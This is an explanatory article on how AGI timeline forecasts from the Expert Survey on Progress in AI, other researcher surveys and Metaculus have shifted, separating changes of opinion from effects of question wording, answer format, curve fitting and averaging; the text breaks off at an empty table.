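# How far AGI forecasts have moved on questions whose wording stayed the same

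## The surveys, the forecasting platform and the questions they repeat

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are estimates of when AI systems will match or overtake people across most kinds of work. Some come from surveys of AI researchers, others from public websites where thousands of volunteers post probabilities and revise them. A difference between an old forecast and a new one sometimes reflects a change of opinion, but it may also arise because the later forecasters answered a different question.

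In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues followed up a 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, but they reworded many of its questions, including the definition of the milestone whose arrival respondents were asked to predict. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2016 survey, repeated it in 2022 and kept almost all of the original text. In its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the group warns that much of the 2019 data is "not directly comparable" with either of its own rounds.

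The safer method is a same-wording comparison, which uses only answers given at different times to a question whose text and definitions did not change. A shift is the change in the answer to one such question between two dates. A wording gap is the difference between the answers to two differently worded questions asked at the same time. A before-and-after comparison that ignores changes in wording combines the shift and the wording gap, so readers can't tell how much of the total difference comes from changed opinion.

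The term AGI has no agreed test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, uses it for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level in many domains, which is close to the language of OpenAI's founding charter. Other definitions depend on whether a system pursues goals of its own or whether it transforms the economy. To name a year, a forecaster also needs to know how much work counts as "most", which humans set the level, and whether a machine still qualifies if it costs more than the person it replaces. Question writers have to settle such points in the text, and they do so differently.

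Surveys have defined the same term differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, report a survey of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013 that defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to handle most professions at least as well as a typical person. The 2016 survey used the same term but required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system that could replace the average accountant, translator, radiologist and most other professionals, but could not wire a house, would meet the first definition and fail the second. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) explains that the organisers made the change partly because they feared people had taken the older phrase to mean a fairly low level of performance.

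*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2016 results, notes that surveys with easier definitions should produce earlier dates, other things being equal. Yet it compares its forecast with one from *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) and calls the two questions "almost identical", although Walsh used an easier standard, most professions at the level of a typical human. If Grace and colleagues could let this difference pass after writing the harder definition themselves, a reader who sees only the label has little chance of noticing it.

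### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a questionnaire that AI Impacts and its collaborators have put to AI researchers in several rounds, all led by Katja Grace. The organisers collect the names of everyone who recently published at certain leading venues and email those whose addresses they can find. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS (called NIPS in 2016) and ICML. In 2023 the organisers added three conferences and a journal.

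| Round | When researchers answered | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3 May to 28 June | Authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 352 |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August | A random half of the authors at the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML conferences | 738 |
| 2023 | October | Authors who published in 2022 at any of six venues | 2,778 |

The survey had a fourth round in 2024, but only three rounds had been published by 31 October 2025, when Grace wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2024 results were "coming soon".

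Two of the survey's questions concern machines that outperform people at all kinds of work, and the organisers randomly assign each respondent to one of them. The first is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents should ignore any part of a task where being human is itself an advantage, such as being acceptable as a juror. They should also assume that scientific work continues without major disruption, even if they expect, for example, a world war in the 2030s.

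The second question asks about full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is "fully automatable" when people could build machines that, without help, do its work better than humans and at lower cost, and FAOL arrives when this is true of all occupations. Before forecasting FAOL, respondents give forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to become fully automatable.

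Both questions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." If a hospital kept its surgeons for twenty years after a cheaper and better machine became possible, because of the law, habit or patients' fears, respondents should not add those years to their forecasts. The 2026 review describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which contradicts this instruction.

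The full HLMI definition that AI Impacts gives for the 2016 round matches, word for word, the one in its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The 2017 paper is a less useful source for the wording because it prints only the definition's first sentence, leaving out the jury example and the feasibility instruction, which were already there in 2016. Elsewhere in the questionnaire, Grace lists some new questions and small edits made to keep some task descriptions accurate.

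### Two answer formats and one curve

Someone who is unsure when HLMI will exist can't sensibly answer with one number, so each ESPAI respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Each respondent answers in one of two randomly assigned formats and keeps that format for the whole survey.

An invented respondent, Maria, opens the questionnaire in the summer of 2022. In the fixed-probabilities format, she estimates how many years it will take until HLMI is 10%, 50% and 90% likely to exist. She writes 10, 30 and 70. In the fixed-years format, she estimates how likely HLMI is to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. If her beliefs are the same, she should write something like 10%, 30% and 65%.

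The 40-year date in the HLMI question was a mistake in the 2016 questionnaire. Most fixed-years questions in the survey, including FAOL, use 10, 20 and 50 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the organisers kept the 40 so that later rounds would match earlier ones.

Maria's answers from both formats fall on one rising line when plotted with years along the bottom and probability up the side. This line is a cumulative probability curve, and its height at any year is the chance that the event has happened by then. The curve can flatten but never fall, because an event that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2050. Some respondents give probabilities that decline over time, and the organisers discard those answers as logically impossible. The curve doesn't have to reach 100%, and a few respondents write "never" for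 one of the dates.

The 50% year is the year in which the curve reaches 50%. Maria's is 2052, thirty years after she answered. She states that year directly in the fixed-probabilities format. In the fixed-years format, she gives a probability of 30% by 2042 and 65% by 2062, so the organisers have to draw a curve through her answers to find where it reaches 50%. They do this for every respondent and average the curves to get the aggregate forecast. Newspapers usually quote the 50% year of that forecast.

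That figure can mislead in two ways. First, it is the year by which Maria gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing, not the year in which anyone expects it to arrive. She leaves a 10% chance that it will still not exist in 2092. Second, it is a calendar year, whereas respondents in the fixed-probabilities format answer in years from the present. If Maria took the survey again in 2023 and still wrote "30 years", her 50% year would move to 2053. To keep it at 2052, she would have to write "29 years". A forecast may therefore come a year closer even though the forecaster has not changed her mind, so shifts are easier to read in calendar years.

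### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website that publishes questions about future events and combines the answers. Anyone can sign up and forecast without proving expertise, so its participants are a very different group from the authors ESPAI invites. Forecasters don't stake money as they would in a betting market. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, they compete for accuracy scores, leaderboard places and, in some tournaments, cash prizes.

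Each ESPAI survey collects forecasts at one point in time, while a Metaculus question collects them continuously and often stays open for years. Forecasters can revise or withdraw their answers until the question closes. The site displays a community prediction, which is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It hides this figure for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers do not anchor the rest. After that, new forecasters can see the community prediction before they answer, whereas ESPAI respondents cannot see how others have answered.

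Every Metaculus question has resolution criteria, the written conditions under which staff will declare an outcome. The site compares them to a legal contract. Administrators can clarify the criteria of an open question but are wary of changing its meaning, since people who have already forecast could unfairly lose points. This caution makes it possible to compare old and new forecasts on a Metaculus question under the same wording.

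The questions about human-level AI take two forms. Some ask for a date, and forecasters answer by spreading their probability over a range of possible dates. This produces a whole cumulative curve, and the median of the community's curve corresponds to the 50% year. Others ask for the probability that the event will happen before a fixed deadline, which gives a single point on the curve. Based on her 2022 beliefs, Maria would answer a date question with a spread centred on 2052, and a question about HLMI before 2040 with roughly 25%.

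A change of mind therefore appears in years on a date question and in percentage points on a deadline question. The points can't be converted into years without knowing the rest of the curve. If Maria's probability for 2040 rose from 25% to 50%, her 50% year would move to 2040, about twelve years earlier than before. If it rose to just 40%, we would know only that her curve is higher at 2040. The whole curve might have shifted to earlier years, or she might have become more confident of an early arrival without changing her long-run view.

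### The questions that recur

Three Metaculus questions are relevant here, but only one is older than 2020. Anthony posted that one, *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (2016), as a deadline question about five months after the first ESPAI round closed. The best-known date question, Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020, and the companion question about a more demanding system opened later. For 2016 to 2019, these questions therefore provide a record of one probability but no record of a date. The early points on any chart that extends a Metaculus AGI date back to 2016 must come from another source.

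- **HLMI** (ESPAI): first asked in May 2016, and again in June 2022 and October 2023.
- **FAOL** (ESPAI): the same three rounds, along with questions about single occupations and narrower tasks such as folding laundry.
- **The parity question** (Metaculus): opened 1 December 2016. Will machines match human experts in a set examination before 2040?
- **The weak AGI question** (Metaculus): opened 18 January 2020. When will someone announce the first "weakly general" AI system?
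- **The general AI question** (Metaculus): opened after the weak AGI question. When will someone announce the first general AI system, by a stricter standard?

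## How much wording alone changes the answer

ESPAI randomly assigns each respondent to forecast either HLMI or FAOL, which makes it possible to measure the effect of wording directly. In 2023, 1,714 researchers forecast HLMI and 774 forecast FAOL. Random groups of these sizes should hold nearly the same opinions about AI, so a large difference between their forecasts must come from the questions.

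### Every task or every occupation

| Round | 50% year for HLMI | 50% year for FAOL | Wording gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 (or 2136) | 77 years (or 75) |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

There are two versions of the FAOL year for 2016. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues reported an even chance after 122 years, which gives 2138. In the abstract they rounded the figure to 120, which matches the 2136 they printed in 2025. The two-year difference hardly matters here, because even the smallest gap in the table is more than five times the 13 years by which the HLMI forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

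HLMI and FAOL should arrive at almost the same time. A surgeon's job consists of tasks such as reading scans, making incisions and deciding when to stop, and a machine that is better than people at every task is better at all of these. The same is true if surgery is treated as one large task. FAOL therefore can't come after HLMI. It might come slightly earlier, because some tasks belong to no occupation and the FAOL definition requires only that the machines "could be built". Yet respondents expected FAOL decades after HLMI. AI Impacts points out that in 2016 they even expected HLMI before the automation of a single occupation, AI researcher, with a median wait of 40 years for HLMI and 50 for AI researcher.

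The organisers meant the two questions as different ways to estimate the same quantity. In the 2022 AI Impacts questionnaire, the FAOL questions appear under the heading "HLMI via jobs". The survey also uses a third method, in which researchers say how long they have worked in their area and how much of the distance to human-level performance that area has covered in that time. Grace and colleagues report that extrapolating those rates gave a median of 19 years in 2023, against 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. The 19-year figure describes progress in one area at a time, so it isn't a forecast for all human work, but it is much closer to the HLMI median than to the FAOL one.

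Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap. Respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than the definitions imply. They also note that the questionnaires differed in a condition about science and in the order of the questions, either of which could matter.

Only the HLMI question assumes that science continues undisrupted, but this difference probably explains little of the gap between the forecasts. Someone who fears a world war in the 2030s should give later dates for FAOL because of it. In 2016, though, the median chance of arrival within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL. Since HLMI implies FAOL, a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance in an undisrupted world must give FAOL at least 10% multiplied by the chance that the world stays undisrupted. An answer of 0.01% would therefore require the chance of an undisrupted world to be no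 more than one in a thousand. Few researchers can have been 99.9% sure that a catastrophe would disrupt science before 2036.

Question order may better explain the gap between the FAOL and HLMI answers. Just before the FAOL question, respondents are asked about a list of occupations, ending with one they expect to be among the last automated. In 2016, the median estimate for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years for that last occupation and 90 years for FAOL. The estimates for a 10% and a 90% chance were 50 and 200 years for both. Respondents seem to have based their FAOL answers on their dates for that occupation. Respondents to the HLMI question get no such prompt, and may judge "every task" by whichever tasks come to mind.

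If so, the FAOL group may have given the more careful answer, or a single job that seemed hard to automate may have made them too pessimistic. The survey can't show which, because everyone who forecasts FAOL has gone through the list of jobs first. Asking some people about FAOL without the list, and others about HLMI after it, would separate the effect of question order from the effect of the definition.

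### Asking for years or for probabilities

The answer format changes forecasts even when the definition stays the same. Unlike Maria's answers, those of real researchers differ between the two formats. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-probabilities format gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years. The median respondent in the fixed-years format, asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years, answered 30%.

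In the 2023 round, respondents given the fixed-probabilities format put a 50% chance 17 years away (about 2040), while those given the fixed-years format put it 34 years away (about 2057). Both groups read the same definition in the same month. The published 50% year of 2047 combines their answers.

The fixed-years format also gave later dates in all three ESPAI rounds, for most of the tasks and occupations in the 2016 survey, and in trials that AI Impacts ran beforehand with paid online workers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) found the same pattern in the 2019 follow-up survey, which they describe in *Forecasting AI Progress*. In their regression on the logarithm of the waiting time, the fixed-probabilities format has a coefficient of −0.57, which means its forecasts were about 43% shorter. They report 57%, apparently because they read the coefficient as a percentage. They ask anyone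 citing the regression to add that none of its significant results would survive a correction for multiple comparisons.

Nobody has established why the effect occurs or which format gives better forecasts. Grace and colleagues found no clear guidance in the forecasting literature, so they averaged the two. Averaging keeps the effect from distorting comparisons between ESPAI rounds, because each round divides its respondents about equally between the formats. The effect can still distort comparisons with surveys that used only one format. Several other expert surveys used only fixed probabilities, so the fair comparison is with the half of the ESPAI sample that answered in that format.

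### A false shift of 117 years

In 2022, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would take over all human work (FAOL) by 2164. In 2023, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at everything (HLMI) by 2047. A journalist who reported that the forecast had moved 117 years earlier in one year would be comparing answers to two different questions.

To separate the shift from the wording gap, we can change one thing at a time. Changing the question first, within 2022, takes us from FAOL to HLMI, and moving on to 2023 then completes the journey:

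2164 − 2047 = (2164 − 2060) + (2060 − 2047) = 104 + 13

On this account, 104 years come from wording and 13 from changed opinion. We can also keep the FAOL question, move from 2022 to 2023, and only then change to HLMI:

2164 − 2047 = (2164 − 2116) + (2116 − 2047) = 48 + 69

Now wording accounts for 69 years and changed opinion for 48. Both splits are correct, but they differ because the FAOL forecast moved 35 years further than the HLMI forecast, shrinking the wording gap by the same amount.

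So no fixed number of years converts an FAOL forecast into an HLMI forecast. Subtracting the 2016 gap of 77 years from the 2022 FAOL forecast would have given 2087 for HLMI, but respondents gave 2060. That 27-year error is twice the size of the shift that the correction was meant to measure.

A ratio works somewhat better. The wait for FAOL was nearly four times the wait for HLMI in both 2022 and 2023, so dividing the FAOL wait by four would have roughly given the HLMI wait in those years. In 2016, however, the ratio was only 2.7. Dividing the 142-year wait for FAOL in 2022 by 2.7 gives an HLMI year of about 2074, which is still 14 years later than the actual forecast.

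Part of the instability probably comes from how far away the FAOL dates are. In 2016, the median respondent in the fixed-years format gave FAOL a 3% chance within 50 years. A probability curve based on such answers has to be extended far beyond them to reach 50%, so small differences in the answers can move that date by decades. The gap between HLMI and FAOL is smaller and steadier at the 10% level, where FAOL came 11 years after HLMI in the 2016 forecast and 10 years after it in the 2023 forecast.

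Mixing the questions can also reverse the apparent direction of a shift. Forecasts for both HLMI and FAOL moved earlier between 2022 and 2023, but comparing HLMI in 2022 (2060) with FAOL in 2023 (2116) would suggest that researchers' forecasts had moved 56 years later.

### The reworded survey of 2019

Zhang and colleagues invited all 2,652 authors from the 2018 ICML and NeurIPS conferences, and 289 supplied usable forecasts of "human-level machine intelligence". They kept the abbreviation HLMI but changed the milestone it referred to.

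| | 2016 wording | 2019 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks |
| Standard | Better and more cheaply than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| Assumption about science | No major negative disruption | None |
| Dates in the fixed-years format | 10, 20 and 40 years | 10, 20 and 50 years |

The 2019 definition took its tasks from O*NET, a database of the work that existing occupations involve. The new standard is easier to meet in two ways, because a machine can cost more than a person and can fail at nearly a tenth of the tasks. Dropping the assumption that science continues without interruption has the opposite effect, since forecasters then have to allow for wars and other disruptions.

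The new sample's 50% year was 2060. For the 2016 survey, Zhang and colleagues give 2058 instead of the published 2061 because they combined the answers using a different method. They found no significant difference between the two surveys and describe the forecasts as stable.

The changed definition makes that description hard to justify. The two-year difference combines a shift in opinion with the effect of the new wording, and the two can't be separated using the new sample alone. If researchers respond sensibly to definitions, an easier milestone should have produced an earlier year, so getting almost the same year would mean that opinion had moved later. But the HLMI and FAOL answers show that researchers sometimes give the later date to the event that should come first. We can conclude at most that the new sample contains no sign of a move towards earlier dates.

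Zhang and colleagues apply this one-way reasoning to narrower milestones. In 2016, respondents forecast when a task would become feasible for a well-resourced lab. In 2019, they forecast when someone would achieve it and make the result public, which is harder. An earlier date in 2019 is therefore good evidence of changed opinion, while a later date might reflect only the added requirement. Forecasts for 13 of the 18 milestones moved earlier. For example, the year by which an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller was given a 50% chance moved from 2059 to 2034.

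*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) suggests how much changing "every task" to "more than 90%" might shift a forecast, because it asked the same people about two similar thresholds. In the summer of 2018, the researchers surveyed attendees at three AI conferences about the tasks that humans are paid to do, and 164 completed the questionnaire. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI systems could collectively do 90% of those tasks at the level of a typical human within 25 years. For 99% of tasks, the figure doubled to 50 years.

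The gap between the forecasts for 90% and 99% of tasks is reasonable, unlike the one between HLMI and FAOL, because doing 99% of tasks is harder than doing 90%. But a reader who overlooks the percentage can mistake this gap for a shift in forecasts. Respondents also forecast when a single, broadly capable system would reach each level. That requirement raised the median for 90% of tasks from 25 years to 32.5, but left the median for 99% unchanged at 50.

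### The 49 researchers who answered twice

Zhang and colleagues also wrote to all 352 respondents from 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier HLMI forecasts. These 49 received the 2016 definition, including the assumption about science and the mistaken 40-year date, and answered in the same format, so both the wording and the people stayed the same. Their aggregate forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, and their combined chance of HLMI by 2050 fell from 31% to 18%.

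A 14-year move is large, but 49 people are too few to establish it. Tests on the two aggregate curves gave p-values of around 0.1, meaning differences this large would occur about one time in ten if opinion had not changed.

The separate results for the two formats give a further reason for caution:

- **Fixed probabilities (27 people):** the median wait for an even chance fell from 47 years to 40, which moves the calendar year from 2063 to 2059. The 10% and 90% dates moved later. A test on all three answers found no significant change (p = 0.86).
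- **Fixed years (22 people):** the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The chances for 10 and 20 years also fell, and the test found a significant change (p = 0.03).

The move to 2076 therefore seems to come mostly from 22 people answering in one format. By 2019, half of this panel gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 40 years, while the other half gave it a 10% chance over the same period.

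The panel can be used to estimate roughly how much the 2019 rewording changed the answer. In 2019, the recontacted researchers gave 2076 under the old definition, and the new sample gave 2060 under the new one. Some of that 16-year difference reflects who was in the panel, because in 2016 its members had given a date four years later than the full sample on identical wording. Subtracting those four years leaves a wording gap of about 12 years, with the easier definition producing the earlier date, as expected. The panel was small, so the true figure could be far from 12, or even zero. In 2022, the full ESPAI sample gave 2060 under the old wording, so if researchers did become more sceptical around 2019, the change didn't last.

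### Other surveys, and one shared definition

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 19 surveys on the timing of human-level AI and observed that forecasts had moved later since 2016. Most aggregate forecasts across the surveys fell between 2035 and 2050, whereas most of those made since 2016 fell between 2040 and 2070. That comparison mixes definitions, because the 2016 ESPAI used a stricter one than earlier surveys.

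The following surveys all asked when some form of human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing, but few of them defined it the same way.

| Survey year | What machines must do | Respondents | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Pass a third-grade school exam | 21 attendees at an AGI conference | 2030 |
| 2009 | Pass a Turing test | The same 21 | 2040 |
| 2009 | Do research worthy of a Nobel Prize | The same 21 | 2045 |
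| 2011 | Reach "human-level machine intelligence" | 35 attendees at a conference on machine intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–13 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 170 people from four groups | 2040 |
| 2017 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 200 AI authors | 2061 |
| 2017 | Do most professions as well as a typical human | 101 robotics experts | 2065 |
| 2018 | Do 90% of paid tasks as well as a typical human | 164 attendees at three AI conferences | 2043 |
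| 2018 | Do 99% of paid tasks as well as a typical human | The same 164 | 2068 |
| 2019 | Do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker | 289 machine learning authors | 2060 |

The figures for 2009 and 2011 come from Müller and Bostrom, who collected earlier surveys before running their own. Their collection includes an electronic vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference marking fifty years of the field. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of voters picked "never". On the same day, only 14% said that people would never understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought. The oldest poll, from about 1972, asked 67 computer scientists about computers showing intelligence "at adult human level". Its wording is much like that of a modern question, but no later survey in the collection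 repeated it.

Surveys with similar definitions can still produce very different forecasts. The 2018 and 2019 surveys both set the threshold at about 90% of paid work, but the years they give for a 50% chance are 17 years apart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues used only the fixed-probabilities format, which tends to produce earlier dates. More than a quarter of their respondents came from a conference devoted to human-level AI, and those attendees expected it sooner than the others.

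Müller and Bostrom's survey and Toby Walsh's are another same-wording pair, at least in their definition. Walsh repeated the 2012–13 question in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, partly to see whether recent advances such as deep learning had brought forecasts forward. The overall medians instead moved later, from 2040 to 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among robotics experts. Taken at face value, this is a shift of more than 20 years.

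Much of that shift probably reflects who answered. Of Müller and Bostrom's 170 responses, 72 came from attendees at AGI conferences, whose median was 2040. The closest match to Walsh's AI authors is a group of 29 of the hundred most-cited authors in AI, whose median was 2050. Comparing Walsh's AI authors with that group cuts the shift to 11 years. Walsh also put the question to 548 readers of a news website, most of them presumably not experts, and their median was 2039. The median answer to the same question, asked in the same month, therefore varied by 22 years or more depending on who was asked.

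The questionnaires differed as well. Müller and Bostrom first asked which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI, and let people choose any year up to 5000. Walsh had respondents judge whether 70 occupations were at risk of automation before they reached the question about HLMI. If thinking about particular jobs pushes forecasts later, as the FAOL answers suggest, this question order could account for some of the remaining 11 years. Walsh also offered no answer options between 2050 and 2075, so the medians of 2061 and 2065 are estimates made by interpolation. Because so much else changed, the two surveys can't show that experts became more sceptical between 2013 and 2017, but they don't support the idea that their forecasts moved earlier either.

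## What else must stay the same for a fair comparison

Two rounds of ESPAI can use identically worded questions and still give different 50% years, because the organisers calculate that year in several steps and may change one of them. Even an unchanged step can make the comparison misleading if it affects answers from different dates differently.

### Years from when?

Respondents in both formats count from the day they take the survey, so "within 20 years" meant by 2036 in the 2016 round and by 2043 in the 2023 round. AI Impacts lists the median fixed-years answers for HLMI in 2016, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists those for 2023.

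| Question | Median answer, 2016 | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 1% (by 2026) | 10% (by 2033) |
| Within 20 years | 10% (by 2036) | 30% (by 2043) |
| Within 40 years | 30% (by 2056) | 50% (by 2063) |

The 20-year answer tripled, but its deadline also moved seven years later. For a fair comparison we need to know what the 2016 group would have said about 2043. A straight line between their answers for 2036 and 2056 gives roughly 17%. So of the 20-point rise, about 7 points come from the later deadline and 13 from changed opinion. (This is only a rough split, since it treats three medians as if they were one person's forecast.)

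The moving deadline can also hide a change in forecasts. If the 2023 median had still been 10%, the raw answers would have shown no change, even though researchers had cut their probability for 2043 from about 17% to 10%.

The same problem affects the fixed-probabilities format, where respondents answer in years. When AI Impacts first reported the 2022 round, it wrote that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016, because the wait for an even chance of HLMI had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six years had passed between the surveys, so the forecast date in that report had moved only two years earlier, from 2061 to 2059.

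Some respondents mistakenly enter a calendar year, such as 2033, when the form asks for a number of years. Grace and colleagues treat any answer between 2000 and 3000 as a calendar year and subtract the year of the survey. This is sensible, although in a 2023 survey it would turn an intended answer of 2,500 years into 477.

The dates also have to be the same number of years away in each round, which is why the organisers kept the mistaken 40-year date in the HLMI question. If they had corrected it to 50 years in 2022, they would have fitted the new curves to a different third point. Real answers rarely lie on one smooth curve, so that change alone could have moved the 50% year. Anyone reusing the question can find the dates respondents saw in the questionnaire. The appendix to Grace and colleagues' 2017 paper lists them incorrectly as 10, 25 and 50 years.

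### Fitting a curve to three answers

To turn each respondent's answers into a curve, the organisers used the gamma distribution in all three rounds. It is a standard family of curves for waiting times:

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

F(t) is the probability that the event has happened within t years. The scale θ stretches or squeezes the curve along the time axis. The shape k controls how the probability builds up, including how many times longer it takes to reach 90% than 50%. The constant Γ(k) makes the total probability 100%.

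Take a respondent who gives HLMI a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. (These happen to be the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format in 2023.) The organisers' method, least squares, looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible:

(F(5) − 0.1)² + (F(20) − 0.5)² + (F(50) − 0.9)²

The best values are about k = 1.59 and θ = 15.6 years. The resulting curve comes close to all three answers but doesn't pass through any of them.

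| Years ahead | Respondent's answer | Best-fitting gamma curve | Gamma curve forced through the first two answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 9.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 50% | 50.4% | 50% |
| 50 | 90% | 89.5% | 88.6% |

The last column shows why the curve can't match this respondent's answers exactly. It has two adjustable parameters, so it can match two answers, but a third will fit only by chance. This respondent's time to 50% is four times their time to 10%, and only a shape of k ≈ 1.52 gives that ratio. The 20-year answer then sets the scale. With both parameters set, the curve reaches 90% between years 52 and 53, whatever the respondent said about year 50.

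The error is small for this respondent, whose best-fitting curve reaches 50% about two months too early. Gamma curves fit other people's answers much less well. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gives 99.98%, reducing the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in several thousand. This can happen because least squares penalizes a five-point miss near 99% no more than a five-point miss near 50%. When no gamma curve comes near all three answers, the fitted curve tends to match two and miss the third. Adamczewski found extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers.

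This hardly distorts the published forecast. The aggregate barely moved when Adamczewski refitted the 2023 answers with a penalty that gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%, then with other standard families of curves, and finally with flexible curves that pass through all three points. Adamczewski does not fully understand why the effect is so small. Part of the reason may be that in the worst fits, the curve misses the 10% or the 90% answer, never the 50% one.

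Zhang and colleagues point out that a gamma curve can't properly represent someone who thinks HLMI may never exist, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%. This matters most for the far end of the aggregate curve. It would affect a comparison of 50% years only if the share of such people changed considerably between rounds.

### Cleaning and question order

Answers of "never" are also a problem, because the organisers can't fit a curve to a word. In 2022 they replaced "never" with the largest number of years any other respondent gave, and in 2023 with 100,000,000 years. This change seems like it could create a false shift in the forecasts.

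Grace and colleagues report that the choice of upper limit made no difference to their 2023 analysis. The reason is clear in the most common kind of case, where someone answers, for example, 20 years for 10%, 60 years for 50% and "never" for 90%. A gamma curve that roughly fits the first two answers is already close to 100% after 1,000 years. It misses the third answer by about 10 points whether "never" stands for 1,000 years or 100,000,000, so the fitted curve is almost the same.

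Averaging the raw numbers instead of using the curves gives a very different result. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL in the fixed-probabilities format was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Three answers of "never" would be enough to push the mean of about 390 answers past 750,000 years. Comparing the 2023 mean with one from 2022 would mostly measure the change in coding.

The organisers also discarded about 220 of 5,218 sets of answers about the timing of milestones in 2022 (4.2%), and about 1,360 of 17,793 in 2023 (7.6%). Most of these were incomplete or gave probabilities that fell over time.

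Fixed-years answers that add up to 100% are ambiguous. Someone who writes 20%, 30% and 50% for 10, 20 and 40 years may mean that HLMI is 50% likely within 40 years. Or they may have misread the question and divided 100% among three separate periods, in which case they think HLMI is certain within 40 years. The organisers drop such an answer only if the same person gave probabilities that fall over time elsewhere. Any misread answers that remain make the fixed-years forecasts look later than the respondents intended.

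This rule can remove answers only from the fixed-years format, which gives later dates, so stricter cleaning could shift the combined forecast towards earlier years. After cleaning in 2023, 875 HLMI forecasts remained in the fixed-probabilities format and 837 in the fixed-years format. The two formats' 50% years were 17 years apart, so an imbalance of that size could have made the combined forecast earlier by a few months at most.

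The order of the questions is harder to dismiss. The wording of the HLMI question did not change, but what people have just read can affect how they answer, as the FAOL results suggest. In 2016 the questions about HLMI and FAOL came near the start of the questionnaire. AI Impacts lists "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

The organisers tested another of their 2023 changes, an example about biased AI systems added to a question on safety research. They showed the new version to half the respondents and the old version to the other half, and found no significant difference (p = 0.56). They report no similar test for the new question order, so we don't know whether it contributed to the shift between 2022 and 2023, or in which direction. A few extra questions before the HLMI item seem unlikely to explain all of a 13-year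 move, but we have no measurement of their effect.

### Averaging people who disagree

To average the respondents' curves, the organisers take the mean of everyone's probabilities for each future year.

Tomas and Ines are invented respondents. Tomas gives HLMI an even chance of arriving within 10 years, and his gamma curve has a shape of 3 and a scale of 3.74 years. Ines gives it an even chance within 60 years, and her curve has a shape of 6 and a scale of 10.58 years.

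| Years ahead | Tomas | Ines | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | under 1% | 25% |
| 20 | 90% | 1% | 46% |
| 25 | 96% | 3% | just under 50% |
| 30 | 99% | 7% | 53% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 50% | 75% |

The mean of their forecasts reaches 50% after a little more than 25 years, though Tomas thinks HLMI will almost certainly exist by then and Ines thinks it almost certainly won't.

The mean curve is also nearly flat around its 50% point. By year 20, Tomas's probability has almost stopped rising and Ines's has barely started, so the mean climbs only from 46% to 53% over the next ten years. A small change in either forecast, or in the number of people who hold each one, can therefore move the 50% year a long way. For a group of five people like Tomas and five like Ines, the 50% year is 25 years away. If one person switches from Tomas's forecast to Ines's, it moves to about 39 years away.

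Something like this seems to be happening with FAOL. When Adamczewski plotted the probabilities that the 2023 respondents' curves give for 2080 and 2100, they formed two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The published 50% year, 2116, is not long after those dates, so the mean curve is probably rising slowly there. This is another reason not to read much into the exact size of a shift in FAOL. The HLMI answers are less polarised, so their 50% year should be steadier.

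Taking the median probability for each year instead of the mean made a large difference in Adamczewski's reanalysis, unlike the choice of curve. The median starts out lower than the mean and later overtakes it, which gives a steeper curve and a more confident forecast. Adamczewski prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement.

The other choice that mattered was whether to report HLMI and FAOL separately. Adamczewski argues that they are two ways of asking one question and combines them with equal weight. The table compares the results for the 2023 answers.

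| Method | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
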